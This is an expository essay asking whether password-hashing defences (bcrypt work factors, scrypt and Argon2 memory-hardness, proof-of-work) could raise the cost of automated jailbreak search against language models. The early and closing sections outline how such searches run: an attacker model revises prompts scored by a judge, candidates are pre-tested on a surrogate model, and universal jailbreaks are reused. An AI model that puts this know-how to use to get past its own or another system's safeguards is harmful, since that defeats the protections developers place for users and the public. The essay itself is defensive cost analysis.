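# Can bcrypt-style work factors and memory-hardness slow automated jailbreak search?

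## Password guessing and jailbreak search

The password functions bcrypt and scrypt are designed to slow down programs that guess passwords by the million. bcrypt is the standard example of an adjustable work factor, a setting that fixes how much computation each guess takes. The operator can raise it as hardware improves. scrypt is the standard example of a memory-hard function, which also takes a large amount of memory to compute efficiently, so running many copies at once requires a lot of hardware.

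Companies that run large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to text) also face automated guessing. Programs try one wording after another until one gets a forbidden answer out of the model. Since both attacks rely on repeated attempts, a defender might hope to adapt the password remedy by attaching a price, a delay or a computational puzzle to every request.

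### How password guessing works

A computer needs a stored record to check passwords against. Early time-sharing systems kept the passwords themselves in a file. In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson (1979) recalled an incident at MIT in the early 1960s, when a software error swapped two administrators' temporary files and every terminal printed the password file at login. Their own system, Unix, stored only an encrypted form of each password. Such a record is now called a password hash. It is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At login, the computer hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored value.

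A thief who copies the file of password hashes cannot reverse them, but can hash candidate passwords as the login program does and compare the results with the stolen hashes. This offline guessing happens on the attacker's own machines, where the defender can neither see nor limit it. In online guessing, the attacker tests guesses against the live service, which can count, delay or refuse them. In both cases, as *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023) describes, the attacker continues until a guess succeeds or the budget runs out.

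In *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, Provos and Mazières (1999) introduced bcrypt with offline guessing in mind. They observed that a system can detect and slow online guessing fairly easily, but once the password hashes leak, the only protection left is the computation needed to check each guess. According to *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022), a guessing program's speed is a considerable advantage offline but hardly matters online, where the attacker runs out of permitted guesses long before running out of computing time.

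Under the first Unix scheme, checking one guess took 1.25 milliseconds on a PDP-11/70 minicomputer, so an attacker could try a dictionary of 250,000 words in about five minutes and every five-letter lower-case string in about four hours. Morris and Thompson examined 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely. About 86% were very short, consisted of five or six letters, or appeared in a dictionary or a list of names. The five-minute dictionary search recovered about a third of the 3,289. Morris and Thompson judged the scheme far too fast and, before publishing, replaced it with a much slower one based on the DES encryption standard, which added about half a second to a login.

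Slower hashing alone would still have let the thief reuse work. After hashing one candidate, a program could compare the result with every entry in the file, or in files from many computers, with almost no extra computation. It could also hash a whole dictionary in advance and look up new hashes in it. A salt prevents both. It is a random value that the system stores with each password hash and mixes into the computation, so that work against one hash is useless against another. Morris and Thompson used a 12-bit salt, which gave each password 4,096 possible hashes, so testing one word against a large collection took 4,096 times as much work. bcrypt uses 128 bits. The current US federal standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires at least 32. A salt does not protect a single password from someone who wants only that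 one.

It also does not stop an attacker from dividing up the work. No guess depends on the result of any other, so one machine can take the first thousand words and another the next thousand, and they need not communicate until one finds a match. *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute-Force Attacks* (2018) studies the extreme case, in which the machines do not coordinate at all. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit the job because they run the same short program on thousands of pieces of data at once. Someone logging in has only one password to check, so they gain nothing from this. Provos and Mazières gave an earlier example, a programming technique called bitslicing that computes many encryptions side by side. It greatly sped up searches against the old Unix hash but did not make logins faster.

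### How jailbreak search works

Users reach a deployed model through accounts, either on a chat page or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters, usually smaller AI models, that screen both requests and answers. In July 2026, Anthropic described four layers of protection for its Claude Fable 5 model: these filters (which it calls classifiers), access controls, the model's own safety training, and monitoring after the fact. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls such layering defence-in-depth, since it limits the damage when one safeguard fails. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

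A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give output its safeguards exist to prevent. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines success formally. The attacker applies a transformation *T* to a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would refuse, and receives the response *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(*R*, *P*), a function that tests whether the response fulfils the original request, returns true. The function takes *P* rather than *T*(*P*) because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

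Judging whether a jailbreak worked is less exact than checking whether two hashes match, because a model can answer partly, vaguely or wrongly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past every safeguard and still get poor information, and any count of successful jailbreaks depends on how good an answer the judge requires.

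Automated jailbreak search uses a program to propose, test and revise candidate jailbreaks without a person writing or refining each one. NIST (2025) describes a common arrangement in its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. An attacker model writes a candidate prompt and sends it to the target model, which is the deployed model with its filters. A judge scores the target's reply, then the attacker model revises the prompt and the loop repeats. The program needs only the ability to send requests to the attacker model, the target and the judge.

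The last step, revising, has no counterpart in offline password guessing. A wrong password produces a hash that doesn't match, and the mismatch gives no information about how close the guess was. The typical attacker in Xu and colleagues' survey can't see the model's internals but reads its replies, including refusals, and adapts. Also, usually only one password opens a given account, while many different prompts might produce the same forbidden answer.

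### What an attack costs

One identity covers both kinds of search:

expected cost = number of attempts × cost per attempt

The number of attempts a search needs depends on luck, so it is given as an average. For a password drawn uniformly from *M* possibilities, trying each one once takes about *M*/2 guesses. People do not choose passwords uniformly, and *Exact Probability Distribution versus Entropy* (2014) notes that trying likely words first can cut the number drastically. The average for that strategy, called the guesswork, is the sum of *i* × *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the *i*-th most likely password. If every attempt instead had the same independent chance *p* of success, the average would be 1/*p*. This is at best a rough model of jailbreak search, because each candidate builds on the failure of earlier ones.

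A work factor increases the computation each guess requires. (The "α-work-factor" in the password literature instead measures the number of guesses.) Trying every word in the 250,000-word dictionary takes five minutes at 1.25 milliseconds a guess and nearly three days at one second a guess. An attacker with a thousand such machines could cut the three days to about four minutes, but would have to pay for all of them, and the total machine time would still be nearly three days. The attacker can lower the total cost only by finding hardware that makes each guess cheaper, which memory-hardness is meant to prevent.

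Better safeguards raise the number of attempts a successful jailbreak takes. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured this by having human testers attack two filter systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and a scoring rubric rated each answer at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. The testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system, or about one per 53,000, and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, or one per 113,000. The newer system seems to have roughly doubled the attempts needed, but two finds are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubted that this mattered much. The newer system cost about 50% more to run, but later versions reduced this expense sharply.

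For automated search the identity needs a small refinement, because the program uses more than one model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose a way of keeping the accounts. Every reply that the target model generates counts as one target call, even when several arrive in a batch. Counting stops at the first success or when a fixed budget runs out, and calls to the attacker's own model go in a separate column. The total is then

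target calls × cost per target call + attacker calls × cost per attacker call

with a further term for the judge if the attacker runs one. A charge on queries to the deployed model touches only the first product. He and colleagues treat target calls as the scarce resource, since commercial services impose quotas and may suspend accounts that send repeated hostile requests. One feature of their average matters for reading figures of this kind: a request that never succeeds goes in as if it had taken exactly the full budget, so the average understates how many calls the hardest requests would need.

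### Why a work factor suits passwords

A legitimate user of a password system needs one hash per login, or two after a typing mistake, while an attacker needs one for every guess. At one second per hash, a login takes one second of computing and the dictionary search takes 250,000 seconds. Doubling the work factor doubles both times, but the user barely notices the extra second while the attacker needs about three more days of machine time. Provos and Mazières concluded that if people will tolerate a one-second delay, the hash may take up to a second and should not take much less, because a faster hash reduces security without a useful gain in speed. NIST similarly tells operators to set the work factor as high as they can without hurting the performance of the server that computes the hashes, and to increase it over time.

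Even for passwords, a work factor only multiplies the work of each guess, so it gives little protection when an attacker needs few guesses. In Provos and Mazières' definition of a secure password function, the attacker's chance of learning anything is proportional to the work invested times the predictability of the passwords, meaning the probability of the most common one. If one user in a hundred picks the same password, trying it once on every account opens one account in a hundred, and no delay that users would tolerate can prevent this. The NIST guidelines therefore combine the work factor with measures that act on the number of guesses. Services must reject passwords that appear on a list of common or previously leaked ones, and must limit failed logins. NIST also recommends mixing a secret key into the stored hash and keeping the key elsewhere, so that a thief who has the hashes but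 not the key cannot practically test guesses offline.

### What decides whether the idea carries over

Making each query to a language model use more computing resources would burden honest users as well as jailbreak search programs. People log in a few times a day, but they send a chatbot question after question, and a business customer's software may send thousands of requests an hour. The useful measure is headroom, the ratio of the activity a given burden would stop to the activity honest users need, which is enormous for passwords. NIST's taxonomy lists caps on a user's total queries among the possible defences against jailbreaks, but warns that such restrictions may interfere with legitimate uses.

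How much a per-query charge can hinder a jailbreak search depends on how many queries the search needs. At one cent per query, a search that needs ten queries costs ten cents, while one that needs ten million costs $100,000.

An attacker who cracks one salted hash gets one password and must start a new search for the next, whereas a jailbreak may be reusable. Researchers call a jailbreak universal when one strategy works across many forbidden requests; Cunningham and colleagues require it to consistently defeat the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a field. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks covers both the breadth of tasks a technique unlocks and how easily other attackers could obtain it. If many people can use a prompt that one person paid to find, they share the cost of the search. This raises the question of whether a model provider could do anything that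 works like a salt.

A work factor protects a stolen password file because anyone who tests a guess has to compute the slow hash, whatever machine they use. A fee or puzzle added to an online service applies only to requests sent to that service. An attacker can also test prompts on a surrogate model, which the attacker runs privately, and send only the promising ones to the target. How much a fee or puzzle slows the search therefore depends partly on how much of the search can be done on the surrogate and how often prompts that work there also work on the target.

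## How bcrypt and scrypt make each password guess expensive

scrypt demands memory as well as time because its designer, Colin Percival, thought that attackers with custom chips could buy computing time too cheaply for bcrypt's slowness alone to stop them. The same worry applies to any scheme that borrows the idea: a second of computing can cost an honest user far more than it costs a well-equipped attacker.

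### bcrypt step by step

bcrypt builds on Blowfish, Bruce Schneier's encryption cipher, which scrambles 64 bits of data at a time in 16 rounds. Blowfish works from two sets of numbers that it derives from the key. One is a list of 18 subkeys of 32 bits each. The other is a group of four lookup tables, called S-boxes, with 256 entries of 32 bits each. In every round the cipher splits half of the data into four bytes, looks up each byte in its own S-box, and combines the results.

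Deriving those numbers takes far longer than encrypting a block with them. Provos and Mazières made this slow preparation adjustable and called their version EksBlowfishSetup, for "expensive key schedule". It takes a cost, a 128-bit salt and the password, and the whole of bcrypt then runs as follows:

1. Fill the subkeys and S-boxes with the digits of π, so that every computation starts from the same known state.
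2. Run a routine called ExpandKey on the salt and the password. It mixes the password into the subkeys with XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit. It then encrypts half the salt and writes the result over the first two subkeys. It mixes that result with the other half of the salt, encrypts again using the state it has just changed, and overwrites the next two. It continues until it has replaced every subkey and every S-box entry.
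3. Run ExpandKey with the salt as the key, then with the password as the key, and repeat this pair 2<sup>cost</sup> times.
4. Encrypt a fixed 192-bit text 64 times with the finished state, and store the result together with the cost and the salt.

One run of ExpandKey takes 521 encryptions, 9 for the subkeys and 512 for the S-boxes. At cost 12, the third step repeats its pair of runs 4,096 times, so a single guess takes about 4.3 million encryptions. The last step adds only 192. Raising the cost by one doubles the work. Each stored hash includes its own cost, so an operator can use a higher setting for new passwords while the old ones still work.

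Each encryption uses tables that the previous one altered, so an attacker cannot split one guess across several processors. No one can do part of the work before knowing both the salt and the password. The S-boxes occupy 4 KB, and every guess in progress needs its own copy because the contents differ between guesses and keep changing. Provos and Mazières expected this to limit pipelining, in which one circuit handles many computations at once, each at a different stage.

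### What graphics cards achieve against bcrypt

*NVIDIA RTX 4090 Benchmark HC 7.0.0* (slyexe, 2025), posted on the forum of the password-guessing program hashcat, reports how fast a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can test guesses. The card tested 163.4 billion guesses a second against MD5, an old and very fast hash, but 212,600 against bcrypt at cost 5, which means only 32 repetitions. Cost 12 takes 128 times as much work, which reduces the speed to about 1,660 guesses a second.

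There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters. The card would try them all in 1.3 seconds if they were hashed with MD5, in 11 days with bcrypt at cost 5, and in about four years with bcrypt at cost 12. On average, it would find a randomly chosen password in half that time. hashcat's developer replied to the post that newer Nvidia software would make the card much faster, so these times are probably somewhat too long.

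A separate test gave a roughly consistent result. TechSpot reported that the firm Hive Systems tested bcrypt in 2025 with twelve RTX 5090s, the next generation of the card, and that the same set of passwords would take the twelve cards three weeks. That implies about 9,600 guesses a second per card, the rate expected of an RTX 5090 at cost 10.

The 4 KB tables help explain why bcrypt runs poorly on graphics cards. hashcat ran MD5 in groups of 896 threads but bcrypt in groups of 24. Twenty-four sets of S-boxes fill 96 KB, which is nearly all the fast memory available to them in each of the card's 128 processor blocks, so most of the card's arithmetic units are presumably idle.

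Newer hardware still makes guessing faster. In 2017 eight Nvidia Tesla K80 cards, rented from a cloud provider, together made 15,200 bcrypt guesses a second, according to IBM's *The 'Cracken' in action*. In 2025 the single RTX 4090 was 14 times as fast as all eight combined. Adding four to bcrypt's work factor, which multiplies the work by 16, would cancel that gain.

The chips that AI companies buy in bulk are no better at guessing passwords than a gaming card. In March 2026, the password-security company Specops published *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, which compares hashcat results for two data-centre accelerators, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, with those for an RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs about a tenth as much. The RTX 5090 was faster on all five hashes. On bcrypt it made 304,800 guesses a second, against 275,000 for the H200 and 142,300 for the MI300X. Password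 hashing is mostly 32-bit integer arithmetic, while AI chips are built to multiply large tables of low-precision numbers.

Software may explain part of the MI300X's poor result. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* notes that the AMD chip has higher theoretical integer performance and attributes its loss to hashcat's Nvidia-specific tuning. None of the five hashes was memory-hard, and AI accelerators have a lot of fast memory, so the ranking might differ for scrypt.

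### Percival's objection

These figures are all for off-the-shelf hardware. In *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions*, Percival (2009) raised an objection to bcrypt based on chips that an attacker designs specifically for guessing passwords. Percival measures the cost of such an attack in dollar-seconds, the price of the hardware multiplied by the time the search occupies it. Chip designers use a similar measure, area × time, because a chip's price depends largely on its area.

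bcrypt controls the time but needs very little area. Percival estimated that a Blowfish circuit takes 22,000 logic gates and 4 KB of memory. At his figures for chip manufacturing around 2002, that comes to about 0.19 square millimetres of silicon and costs about two cents. By the same estimates, one of these two-cent circuits would compute bcrypt roughly as fast as Percival's laptop did. A thousand dollars would buy some 50,000 of them.

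Operators cannot fix this by raising the cost parameter as computers get faster. Circuits also shrink, so the same money buys more copies of the circuit each year, and an attacker with custom hardware gets more guesses for that money even if the operator keeps the login delay constant. The benchmark above shows how wide the gap may be. At cost 11, an RTX 4090, which sells for well over $1,000, needs about a year on average to find an eight-letter lower-case password. Percival priced the custom circuitry for the same job at $4, excluding the cost of designing the chip and everything around it.

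Scrypt makes each guess require a larger circuit. Doubling the area of a guessing circuit halves the number that fit on a given piece of silicon. Scrypt uses memory to take up that area, because ordinary computers have plenty of it and an attacker cannot shrink it much by clever design.

### Memory-hard and sequential memory-hard

Percival calls an algorithm memory-hard if the space *S*(*n*) it uses grows almost as fast as the number of operations *T*(*n*) it performs. Formally, *S*(*n*) ∈ Ω(*T*(*n*)<sup>1−ε</sup>), where the small ε allows for minor differences between models of a computer. This is close to the most memory an algorithm can use, because a program that runs for a million steps can fill only about a million memory locations.

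That definition describes one way of computing a function, but an attacker may find another. HEKS, a password function that Arnold Reinhold proposed in 1999, is memory-hard with suitable settings. But Percival found that because HEKS's random-number generators have a regular structure, a machine with many processors could jump ahead instead of computing every value in turn. With *L* memory words, this cuts the cost in dollar-seconds by a factor of roughly √*L*, or about a thousand for a million words.

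He therefore added a stronger definition. A function is sequential memory-hard if a memory-hard algorithm computes it in *T*(*n*) operations, and no parallel machine with *S*\*(*n*) processors and *S*\*(*n*) space can compute it in a time *T*\*(*n*) such that

*S*\*(*n*) × *T*\*(*n*) = O(*T*(*n*)<sup>2−*x*</sup>) for any *x* > 0.

In plain terms, space multiplied by time has to grow as the square of the honest running time, however many processors the attacker brings.

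### ROMix, the core of scrypt

scrypt gets this property from a short procedure called ROMix. It takes a block of data *B*, a hash function *H* and a number *N*, which serves as the work factor:

```
1  X ← B
2  for i from 0 to N − 1:
3      V[i] ← X
4      X ← H(X)
5  for i from 0 to N − 1:
6      j ← (X read as a number) mod N
7      X ← H(X XOR V[j])
8  output X
```

Line 1 copies the input into a working value *X*. Lines 2 to 4 hash *X* repeatedly and save each value in a table of *N* entries. Lines 5 to 7 run *N* more rounds. In each round, line 6 uses the current *X* to pick a table entry at random, and line 7 mixes that entry into *X* and hashes the result. Line 8 returns the final *X*.

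The security comes from line 6, where each round needs a table entry that nobody can predict until the previous round has finished. An attacker must either keep the whole table in memory or store part of it and recompute missing entries as they are needed. Each entry depends on the one before it, so recomputing one means hashing forward from the nearest earlier saved value, a sequential process that extra processors don't speed up.

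An attacker can save memory by storing only one in every *k* table entries and recomputing the others when needed. Memory falls to *N*/*k* entries, but each lookup takes an average of (*k* − 1)/2 extra hashes. The total time becomes *N*(*k* + 3)/2 hashes, so memory × time is *N*<sup>2</sup>(*k* + 3)/(2*k*). This product is 2*N*<sup>2</sup> with the full table (*k* = 1) and about 0.6*N*<sup>2</sup> when the attacker stores one entry in 16. No value of *k* brings it below 0.5*N*<sup>2</sup>, so the attacker can reduce it by at most a factor of four.

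Scrypt calls PBKDF2, an older password function, before and after ROMix. The first call stretches the password and salt into one or more blocks for ROMix, and the second condenses the results into the final hash. Inside ROMix, the hash *H* mixes blocks of 128*r* bytes. Percival chose large blocks because computers read long runs of memory much more efficiently than scattered small pieces, and he suggested *r* = 8, or 1 KiB per block. The parameter *p* sets how many independent blocks are mixed this way, and raising it adds computation without raising the memory requirement.

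### How much memory, and what it costs

One scrypt guess needs 128 × *N* × *r* bytes. At *r* = 8, that is 16 MiB for *N* = 2<sup>14</sup>, the setting Percival used for logins, and 1 GiB for *N* = 2<sup>20</sup>, his setting for encrypting files. A graphics card with 24 GiB of memory, such as the RTX 4090, could hold 1,536 login guesses or 24 file-encryption guesses at once. It could also hold more than six million sets of bcrypt's S-boxes.

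Doubling scrypt's *N* doubles the size of the table and the number of hashes. The attacker needs twice as much memory for twice as long, so the hardware cost of a guess quadruples while the honest user waits only twice as long. With bcrypt, doubling the wait only doubles the attacker's hardware cost. Raising *N* from 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>20</sup> multiplies scrypt's running time by 64 and the hardware cost by 64<sup>2</sup>, or 4,096.

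Percival's estimates for chip manufacturing turn this into money. The memory for a login guess would occupy 13.4 square millimetres and cost about $1.34, compared with two cents for a whole bcrypt circuit. The memory for a file-encryption guess would cost about $86. He then worked out what an attacker would have to spend on hardware to find a random password in one year on average:

| Function and time on Percival's laptop | 8 lower-case letters | 8 characters of any kind | 10 characters of any kind |
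|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | under $1 | under $1 | $1,100 |
| bcrypt, cost 11 (95 ms) | $4 | $130,000 | $1.2 billion |
| scrypt, *N* = 2<sup>14</sup> (64 ms) | $150 | $4.8 million | $43 billion |
| bcrypt, cost 16 (3.0 s) | $130 | $4.3 million | $39 billion |
| scrypt, *N* = 2<sup>20</sup> (3.8 s) | $610,000 | $19 billion | $175 trillion |

Percival estimates that scrypt costs 35 times as much to attack as bcrypt at the login setting, and about 4,000 times as much at the file-encryption setting. His scrypt figures already include the attacker's fourfold saving from recomputing table entries.

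Percival warned that the dollar amounts are very approximate. They cover only the cryptographic circuits, and he thought boards, power and cooling might raise them tenfold. Newer chip technology and better circuit designs might each lower them tenfold. The ratios between functions are more reliable, because many of these errors affect all the rows alike. Even so, the first column shows that a work factor does little to protect a weak password. At the login setting, scrypt raises the price of cracking a password of eight lower-case letters from $4 to $150.

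### The proof that scrypt is memory-hard

Percival also offered a proof that ROMix is sequential memory-hard, but it was wrong. Alwen, Chen and colleagues pointed this out in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard* (2017) and supplied a correct proof. They also replaced his measure, peak memory multiplied by running time, because it overstates the resources used by an algorithm that needs a lot of memory only briefly. An attacker running many guesses on shared memory could stagger them so that their peaks fall at different times.

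Cumulative memory complexity avoids this problem by adding up the memory actually in use at every step of the computation. For a hash with *w*-bit outputs and a table of *n* entries, Alwen and colleagues proved that any method of computing ROMix has, except with negligible probability, a cumulative memory complexity above

(1/25) × *n*<sup>2</sup> × (*w* − 4 log *n*).

The logarithm has little effect at typical settings, so total memory use, summed over all steps, grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>*w*. No function that makes about *n* hash calls can require more, because a program that saves every output holds at most about *nw* bits over about *n* steps.

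In this argument, each round is a challenge to produce the table entry at a random index. An attacker who has stored the equivalent of *p* entries when the index appears will, at least half the time, need on the order of *n*/*p* further hashes to produce the right one, so answering quickly requires a large memory at that moment. The hard part was accounting for attackers who store combinations of entries rather than the entries themselves, or who empty their memory between challenges and refill it in time for the next. The indices must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them all in advance could keep only the entries needed soon, and their memory use, summed over time, would grow only as *n*<sup>1.5</sup>.

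The theorem has practical limits because it models the hash as a perfectly random function and its constant is loose. Running ROMix the straightforward way has a cumulative complexity of about 1.5*n*<sup>2</sup>*w*, so the proof alone does not rule out an attack with about 1/37 of that complexity. It does rule out an attack whose advantage keeps growing as the defender raises *N*.

### Argon2 and current settings

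scrypt has a weakness of a different kind. Because the password determines which table entries it reads, someone running a program on the same machine might learn about the password by timing memory accesses. Functions that read memory in a fixed order avoid this, but Alwen and colleagues note that no such function can reach the full *n*<sup>2</sup> growth. Argon2, which won a public competition for password hashes in 2015, offers a compromise.

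*Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications* (Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, 2021) specifies Argon2. The function hashes the password, salt and settings into a 64-byte seed, then fills memory with 1,024-byte blocks, computing each from the previous block and one other earlier block. It can make more passes over the memory, as many as the operator chooses, before it condenses the last blocks into the final hash. The operator sets memory and the number of passes separately, whereas raising scrypt's *N* increases memory and time together. Argon2's mixing step also includes multiplications, which slow down custom chips but barely slow ordinary processors.

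Argon2d picks the earlier block based on the data, as scrypt does, while Argon2i picks it in a fixed pattern. Argon2id, the recommended variant, uses the fixed pattern for the first half of the first pass and the data after that. According to Biryukov and colleagues, the best known ways of trading memory for computation reduce an attacker's area × time by a factor of about 2.1 for Argon2id with one pass and 1.33 with more passes, but by a factor of 5 for Argon2i with one or two passes.

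Recommended settings vary widely. For general use, Biryukov and colleagues suggest 2 GiB of memory and one pass, or 64 MiB and three passes where memory is limited. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft internet standard from August 2026, sets the minimum at 2 GiB and two passes. It recommends scrypt only where Argon2 is unavailable, and bcrypt only for existing systems. The web page *Minimum Password Settings*, last updated in 2022, recommends much lower settings because it bases them on a target rate for the attacker, apparently 10,000 guesses a second on one fast graphics card.

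| Setting | Memory per guess | Guesses that fit in 24 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| Argon2id, one pass (Biryukov and colleagues, first choice) | 2 GiB | 12 |
| Argon2id, three passes (Biryukov and colleagues, second choice) | 64 MiB | 384 |
| Argon2id, one pass (*Minimum Password Settings*) | 46 MiB | 534 |
| scrypt, *N* = 2<sup>17</sup> (Whited) | 128 MiB | 192 |
| bcrypt, cost 12 (Whited) | 4 KB | over 6 million |

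Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a graphics card can move data in and out of memory, limits guessing as well as capacity does. *Minimum Password Settings* bases its figures on bandwidth. One pass of Argon2 moves about twice the memory it fills, so a card that moves 960 billion bytes a second could test at most about 220 guesses a second when each guess fills 2 GiB, however many guesses fit in its memory at once.

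Tests on real hardware suggest that memory-hardness works as intended. Specops' *Does Argon2 Mean Your Password is Uncrackable?* reports that eight RTX 5090s made only 490 Argon2id guesses a second in July 2026, while a single server processor made 730. The processor costs about $2,100, and each of the eight cards can cost more than $5,000. The processor ran a different guessing program, so software accounts for some of the difference, and Specops doesn't give the Argon2 settings, so the speeds are hard to compare with other tests. Still, the graphics cards didn't have the enormous lead they have on MD5.

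At 490 guesses a second, trying every eight-letter lowercase password would take 13.5 years. Specops puts the rent for comparable hardware at about $5 an hour, so the full search would cost nearly $600,000. Trying the ten million most common passwords against one account would take less than six hours and cost about $28.

Future cryptanalysis could weaken these functions, but not every flaw in their components would matter. Percival observed that ROMix needs its internal hash to be slow to iterate, even for someone with many processors and some precomputed values, but does not need it to resist the usual cryptographic attacks, such as finding two inputs with the same output. A shortcut through those iterations would be damaging, as would a much better way to trade memory for time than the ones Biryukov and colleagues list. Whited's August 2026 draft still recommends Argon2id for all new systems.

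### When a cracker gives up

Whether a higher cost per guess protects anyone depends on what a cracked password is worth. Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2018), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, modelled an attacker who wants to make money, knows which passwords are popular and tries them in order of popularity. If a cracked password is worth *v* and a guess costs *k*, the attacker makes guess number *t* as long as

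*v* × *p<sub>t</sub>* > *k* × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> − … − *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of users with the *t*-th most popular password. The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the expected cost, since the attacker pays for guess *t* only if all the earlier ones failed. The same reasoning applies to anyone who pays for each attempt, including someone searching for jailbreaks: they carry on while the value of success times the chance that the next attempt works exceeds the price of that attempt.

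Blocki and colleagues estimated password popularity from frequency data on 70 million Yahoo! users. The share of users whose password is among the *t* most popular closely fits the curve 0.0211 × *t*<sup>0.2166</sup>. On this curve, one guess opens about 2% of accounts, a million guesses open about 42%, and 54 million open all of them.

Because of this shape, the odds that the attacker's next guess is right fall at first and then improve. Passwords further down the list are less common, but each failed guess leaves fewer possibilities. The odds are lowest after about 18 million guesses, when the attacker has cracked 78% of the passwords, so an attacker who finds it worthwhile to continue at that point will continue to the end. For the Yahoo! data, this happens whenever a password is worth more than 22.5 million times the cost of a guess.

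Blocki and colleagues concluded that the bcrypt settings in several well-known breaches gave users almost no protection. The dating site Ashley Madison used bcrypt with a cost parameter of 12. From the economics of Bitcoin mining, they estimated that one SHA-256 hash costs $7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which puts the threshold for profitable cracking at Ashley Madison's setting below a tenth of a cent per password. Stolen Yahoo! passwords sold for $0.70 to $1.20, and earlier surveys of the black market found prices of $4 to $30.

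That calculation assumes one repetition inside bcrypt takes no longer than one SHA-256 hash, but on slyexe's RTX 4090 it takes as long as about 3,250. Correcting this raises the threshold at cost 12 to about $2, which is more than the Yahoo! passwords sold for. Custom chips would narrow the difference, and Percival's hardware estimates suggest a threshold of a few tens of cents. bcrypt at cost 12 may therefore deter some attackers who use graphics cards, but probably not one with custom chips.

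The case for memory-hard functions is stronger. In the model, their cost per guess grows with the square of the running time, so a short delay gives much more protection. A function running for about a tenth of a second would stop an attacker who values passwords at $30 from cracking all of them. Blocki and colleagues also calculated limits that do not depend on the fitted curve, and found that a memory-hard function could keep the share of cracked Yahoo! passwords to about 22% without delaying logins by a full second. It cannot bring that share close to zero, because about 1% of the users have the same most popular password.

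### The server pays for the work factor too

A larger work factor would raise all these numbers, but the server has to compute the same function at every login, so NIST ties the setting to the server's performance. Suppose a large service handles 1,000 logins a second at its busiest and each hash takes a quarter of a second, the delay that Whited considers acceptable. The service then has 250 hashes in progress at any moment. With bcrypt, they keep 250 processor cores busy but use only about a megabyte of memory. With Argon2id at 2 GiB, they also use 500 GiB of memory, which the operator has to buy for the peak even if most of it is idle at night.

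The acceptable delay depends on how often people face it. Whited notes that someone unlocking an encrypted disk at startup may not mind waiting more than a second, while a person signing in to a messaging service may notice a full second. Software that checks access tokens many times a second may need a much lower setting. Biryukov and colleagues allow three seconds and 6 GiB for disk encryption but half a second for a login. When waiting time is the constraint, they recommend a single Argon2id pass over as much memory as possible, since this makes attacks most expensive for a given delay.

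A high work factor also lets attackers overload the service. The server must compute the full hash before it can reject a wrong password, so a flood of false logins ties up its processors and memory while requiring little work from the sender. Limits on login attempts reduce the danger, but the server must apply them before it starts hashing.

Blocki and colleagues suggest that an organisation might remove attackers' hardware advantage by buying the same kind of hardware. A Bitcoin-mining machine that cost about $3,000 at the time computed 14 trillion SHA-256 hashes a second. The organisation could mix a random secret into each password hash, discard the secret, and have the machine search for it at every login. An attacker would have to repeat that search for every guess.

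For a company that runs a language model, the limit on extra computation would be even lower if it did the work on its own servers, because it would pay for that work on every honest question. It could instead make the sender do the computing, and designers of online puzzles have already adopted memory-hard functions for that purpose.

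## Proof-of-work as a charge for service on the internet

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed combating junk email by requiring a sender's computer to evaluate a moderately hard function of each message before sending it. The recipient's computer would check the answer before accepting the message. This would take an ordinary correspondent a few seconds of otherwise unused processor time, but someone sending millions of messages a day would run out of processor time. Proof-of-work is the general name for a puzzle that a client must solve, and the server can check with little computation, before the server handles a request.

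Proof-of-work never became standard for email. Engineers have since used it to defend anonymous websites against floods of connections and, more recently, to keep AI companies' crawlers off public ones. How well this worked has depended heavily on what the attacker wanted.

### Hashcash

Adam Back invented Hashcash independently in 1997. Unlike Dwork and Naor's scheme, it does not need a central authority that holds a secret key. The sender hashes a string that contains the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number called a nonce. The sender then keeps changing the nonce and rehashing until the hash begins with *k* zero bits.

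The output of a good hash function looks random, so each try succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> and the sender computes 2<sup>*k*</sup> hashes on average, or about a million at *k* = 20. The recipient checks the answer with one hash. Raising the work factor *k* by one doubles the sender's work and leaves the recipient's unchanged.

The address in the string works much like a salt, because a solution made for one recipient is useless for another. The time and the nonce let recipients reject old or reused solutions.

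Solving times vary widely because each try is independent of earlier ones. About one solver in 20 needs more than three times the average time, and a solver who has already tried for a long time is no closer to finishing. An operator has to choose a difficulty that unlucky honest users will tolerate. Bulk senders can ignore luck because it evens out over thousands of puzzles.

### Puzzles that are cheap to check

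bcrypt and scrypt would make poor replacements for the hash in Hashcash, because checking an answer costs the server as much as one of the client's tries. Suppose one hash takes a quarter of a second and honest users will wait two seconds. The client has time for eight tries, so the server does an eighth as much work as the client for every request. An attacker could also overload the server with random answers, just as with false logins.

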